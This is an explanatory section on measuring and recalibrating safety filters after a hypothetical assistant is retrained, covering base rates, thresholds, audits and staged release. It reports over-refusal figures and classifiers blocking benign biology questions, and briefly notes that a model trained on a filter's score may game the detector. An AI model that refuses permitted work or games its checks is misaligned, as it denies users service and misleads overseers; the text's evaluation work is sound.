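Suppose retraining lowers the share of the hypothetical assistant's responses that contain personal data the filter should mask, from 0.1% to 0.01%. The operator does not change the filter, which still has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| Per million responses | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| With personal data to mask | 1,000 | 100 |
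| Caught | 980 | 98 |
| Missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 16% | 2% |
| False alarms for each catch | 5 | 51 |

Residents are safer, because 2 responses a month expose personal data instead of 20. But the filter now wrongly masks 51 acceptable responses for each leak it prevents. Retraining hasn't reduced these false alarms, because it hasn't made acceptable responses any rarer.

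The total number of flags falls by only 15%, from 5,975 to 5,098, so an operator who judged the retraining by that total would think it had hardly worked.

### Flags that turn out to be harmless

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried to stop it from writing toxic text, meaning text rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. They removed toxic documents from the training data, steered the model's activations as it wrote, and filtered its output. With the output filter, the model generated up to four texts, stopping at the first with a very low toxicity score.

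The classifier Perspective API scored each text from 0 to 1. In 25 attempts without a prompt, the ordinary model had a 16% chance of producing at least one text that scored above 0.5. With the output filter, the chance was 1%.

Human raters then judged 300 texts from each version. They agreed that toxicity had fallen. But among texts that still scored above 0.75, they found far fewer toxic ones than expected from the scores, and the gap grew as the measures became stronger. After the strongest measures, most texts that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false alarms, many of them caused by mentions of identity. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

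The model was small by today's standards, and the raters often disagreed. Perspective was also trained on online comments, so some of its mistakes may come from scoring a kind of text it wasn't trained on. But falling prevalence would produce the same result with any imperfect classifier.

Google reports something similar about current models, but in much less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor on automated safety tests. Staff reviewed the flagged content and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". The "not egregious" cases may include real violations, and Google gives no counts, so readers can't calculate the precision. Almost the same sentence about losses appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025).

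Some of the results are hard to interpret because counts are missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash's violation rate across several languages was 5.4 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Google calls this a slight regression, but some of the increase could be false alarms.

The choice of detector can change a low measured error rate as much as retraining does. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models to judge responses from 21 open models. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful responses to toxic prompts was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. An operator who tested the old model with the second judge and the new model with the first could measure a tenfold improvement even if the model's behavior had not changed.

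One of the researchers checked 50 of the judges' disagreements by hand and reports agreeing with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. That means the researcher agreed with both judges on at least 38, which makes sense only if the check used broader labels than the judges did.

### Raising the threshold

Whether 51 false alarms are too many for one catch depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the operator tests three thresholds on a month of the new model's responses and gets these results.

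| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (current) | 98% | 0.5% | 2 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.01% | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| Filter off | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | Not applicable |

If one miss does as much harm as *m* wrong masks, the total harm is:

total harm = *m* × misses + false alarms

The next table shows which setting does the least harm, assuming that each threshold had the same recall and false positive rate before retraining.

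| Harm of one miss, in wrong masks | Best setting before retraining | Best setting after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Filter off |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The operator can't measure *m* exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. A resident who finds the library's phone number masked can look it up elsewhere, so *m* might be 20 or 100 for phone numbers. For the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, *m* is far above 1,000, and the operator should keep the threshold unchanged even though 98% of the flags are wrong.

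Different kinds of content need different thresholds. Google Cloud's *Safety overview* describes response filters for Gemini that have a separate blocking threshold for each category of harm. The operator can base each threshold on how likely the content is to be harmful, how severe the harm would be, or both.

An operator can tell whether a lower false positive rate is an improvement only by measuring recall too, because a detector that flags less of everything will also raise fewer false alarms. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) gives an example with language models that check reasoning for errors. When their prompts included an earlier round of checking and repair, the models raised fewer false alarms but also detected slightly fewer real errors, by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. They hadn't become measurably better at telling good reasoning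 from bad. The change was still worthwhile, because false alarms fell by several times as much as detections did.

### Narrowing a rule or retiring it

Narrowing a rule can remove false alarms without losing any catches. Suppose staff read a sample of the 5,000 false alarms and find that about 3,000 are phone numbers of public libraries missing from the directory of public offices. Adding the libraries to the directory removes those false alarms and raises precision from 2% to about 5%, and recall stays at 98%.

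Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a much larger change of this kind. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false alarms but accepted them because Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85%.

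Anthropic says the new classifier still generally responds to harmful content but doesn't report recall for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more. The case also shows that a new model sometimes needs a stricter filter at first. Each miss can do more harm when the model is more capable, even if the model produces prohibited content less often. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* similarly warns that its safeguards may affect legitimate security work while the company calibrates its policies and classifiers.

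Sending a question to another model also does less harm than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. The assistant could similarly replace each masked phone number with a link to the directory of public offices. This would reduce the harm of a false alarm and make a lower threshold easier to justify.

The operator should retire a rule when its false alarms do more harm than the errors it prevents. The rule that blocks the accusation about Jan Zych is a good candidate if the new model no longer makes that accusation. The operator has more reason to keep a general filter for personal data, because private details can still reach a response through a prompt or a retrieved page.

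### New wording and new kinds of error

The calculations so far assume that the filter's recall and false positive rate stay the same after the model is retrained. These rates could change if the new model writes phone numbers in a different format or explains its refusals at greater length. OpenAI warns users of its moderation service that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A model that explains why it won't help forge a document could cause more false positives than one that simply declines.

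OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the classifier behind that service, so operators may need to recalibrate their thresholds even when their own models haven't changed.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows that a filter threshold can fail badly on new wording. The researchers set a text-similarity filter's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on 192 acceptable replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. By the rule of three, the false positive rate should then be below about 1.6%. When the requests and source documents came in new formats, the filter wrongly flagged 7.8% of Luna's acceptable replies and 35.9% of Sol's. The new threshold had also cut the filter's detection of Luna's failures from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Operators should therefore test a new threshold on formats left out of the calibration set.

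Unfamiliar kinds of failure also reduce recall. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a guard model had an average recall of 33.7% on such failures, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, the same as the assistant's filter. If the assistant's filter did as badly on the new model's 100 bad responses, it would miss 66 of them, more than three times as many as before the retraining, even though there were ten times as many bad responses then.

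A lower threshold would recover only some of these. At a false positive rate of 2%, which would mean 20,000 false alarms a month for the assistant, the guard model's recall was 44.1%. Adding a second detector, which measures how far a text is from familiar examples, raised recall to 56.3%. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the second detector raised recall by only about one percentage point.

Probes are especially sensitive to a change of model because they read the model's activations. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect one model's false answers and then used them on another model. The probes ranked a true and a false answer correctly about half the time, no better than chance. Retraining a model from new random weights might cause the same problem, while light fine-tuning would probably change the activations less. The operator should retrain the probe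 in the first case and at least retest it in the second.

Detectors that read only the text can do better. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that learned from GPT-4o-mini's answers to maths problems and also worked well on answers from other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the researchers held the detector's score on correct answers at about the same level for every model. The test therefore shows that the detector could still separate right answers from wrong ones, and provides little evidence about whether one fixed threshold would work for all the models.

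Retraining can also change which detector works best. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) compares two models on the same question about Dickens. LLaDA gave the same wrong answer, *Bleak House*, all three times, and Dream gave three different wrong answers. A detector that flags inconsistent answers would catch Dream's errors and miss LLaDA's. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) finds that no type of detector is best for every kind of false statement, and recommends using outside evidence to detect errors that a model makes confidently and consistently.

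Retraining on verified data should mainly remove the consistent errors, so a larger share of the remaining errors may be guesses that vary from one answer to the next. An agreement test that added little to the old assistant could therefore be worth trying on the new one.

### What the logs leave out

Residents can rate or report only the responses they receive. After the retraining, 2 responses a month expose personal data, so even if residents report both, the operator would calculate a rate of 2 per million from the complaints. The model's rate without the filter is 100 per million. If the operator turned off the filter because so few residents complained, 50 times as many responses would leak personal data.

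By contrast, counting all 5,098 flags as correct would overstate the amount of personal data the model produces by a factor of 51. Nobody complains that a blocked answer was acceptable, because nobody has read it. A resident may notice that a phone number is masked, but can't tell whether it belonged to a private person.

Reviewing a small random sample of the blocked and masked text corrects this. If staff read 400 of the month's flags and 8 are right, precision is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 4%. The filter therefore caught roughly 100 real leaks, and probably between 50 and 200. Adding the misses estimated from an audit gives the model's unfiltered error rate.

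If a random sample would contain too few real violations, staff can sample more of the high-scoring texts and weight the results to correct for this, as in the audit of misses. Welbl and colleagues did the same when choosing texts for raters.

The operator can also run an experiment on a harmless category, though it shouldn't do this with private addresses. For example, it could leave the warning about opening hours off a random 1% of the responses that would normally carry it, and compare residents' ratings with and without it.

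The logs can also affect the next model if the operator uses them in training. A model trained on the filter's score may learn to score well on the detector without following the policy, so the operator should test it with a detector that wasn't used in training. Welbl and colleagues took this precaution with their output filter, which used one classifier to filter and Perspective to measure the result. When they filtered the training data, they used Perspective for both filtering and measurement, so those scores may be too favorable.

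### Testing a new release

The operator can compare the old and new models in seven steps:

1. Prepare fixed questions, some ordinary and some that have caused errors before. Public safety tests may be too easy, since Google notes that very capable models can score close to 99% on them. The people who train the model shouldn't have access to the questions, a rule that Google follows in its own release tests to prevent overfitting.
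2. Run both models on the questions with the filter off, where no resident can receive the answers.
3. Run both models again with the old filter on.
4. Recalibrate the filter on labelled responses from the new model, and test it on questions left out of the calibration set.
5. Retest every name block and correction with the filter off and on.
6. Release the new model to a small share of residents.
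7. Keep the old model and its filter ready in case something goes wrong.

The operator should count both harmful answers and wrongly withheld ones, because Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two across their 21 models. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one test and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic prompts.

They also conclude, without much support from their own figures, that models from the same family behave similarly, which might tempt an operator to skip some of the tests. On a test of hate speech, the share of harmless prompts refused was 6.6% for Llama 2 7B, 17.1% for Llama 3 8B and 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

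The completed comparison for the hypothetical assistant might look like this. The personal data and false claims come from 2,000 questions that have caused errors before, and the wrong masks come from 10,000 ordinary questions.

| Number of answers | Old model, no filter | Old model, old filter | New model, no filter | New model, old filter | New model, reset filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing personal data | 200 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
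| Containing a false claim | 240 | 60 | 90 | 45 | 30 |
| Accusing Zych, out of 1,200 about him | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable but wrongly masked | 0 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 12 |
| **Corrections** | | | | | |
| Known falsehoods still in at least 1% of relevant answers, out of 40 | 40 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 0 |

Without the filter, retraining reduces the number of answers with a false claim by 63%, from 240 to 90. With the old filter on, the number falls by only 25%, from 60 to 45, because that filter caught three quarters of the old model's false claims but only half of the new model's. An operator would need to compare the unfiltered answers to see how much the retraining helped, and the filtered answers as well to notice that the filter had become less effective.

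The old filter also wrongly masks 90 of the new model's ordinary answers, up from 50. Raising the threshold for phone numbers to 0.8 reduces this to 12. The increase from 1 to 2 leaks is too small to draw a conclusion from, so the operator needs to test more hard questions before it can be sure the higher threshold is safe.

Retraining has fixed 26 of the 40 known falsehoods, including the one about Zych, and staff can move those rules to shadow mode. Another 11 still need their rules. The last 3 get past the old rules because the new model words them differently, so staff have to rewrite those rules.

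### When a language model does the counting

Staff may not have time to read every answer, but using an automatic judge instead can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge detects 90% of answers with a false claim and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If, without a filter, 12% of the old model's answers and 4.5% of the new model's contain a false claim, the judge would flag about 15% and 9%. The flagged share would fall by only 42%, although the true share fell by 63%.

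*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rogan–Gladen correction for this and shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the result. The interval has to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which are estimated from a limited number of human labels. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. That would be too wide to separate 12% from 4.5% reliably, so the assistant's operator would need more labels.

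They also show that fewer labels are needed if the operator starts with a small pilot, then labels more of whichever kind of answer contributes most to the uncertainty. The correction still works if one model makes more errors than the other. But it assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models' answers, so the operator should label some answers from each.

### The first month

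Releasing the new model to 1% of residents gives the operator about 10,000 responses a month. Only about one of them would contain personal data before filtering, so the operator learns almost nothing about misses from the trial. The trial is much more useful for detecting false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the operator should expect about 10 a month, and 100 would be a clear sign of a problem. If nothing unusual happens in the first two weeks, the operator can extend the release to 10% of residents and then to everyone.

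If the operator has to return to the old model, it should also restore that model's thresholds and rules. The new threshold of 0.8 would let through 100 of the old model's 1,000 monthly leaks, compared with 20 at the old threshold.

Going back to the old model would also bring back the accusation against Zych. The operator should therefore keep the filter rule about him until it no longer needs the old model as a backup, and then delete both the rule and the model.
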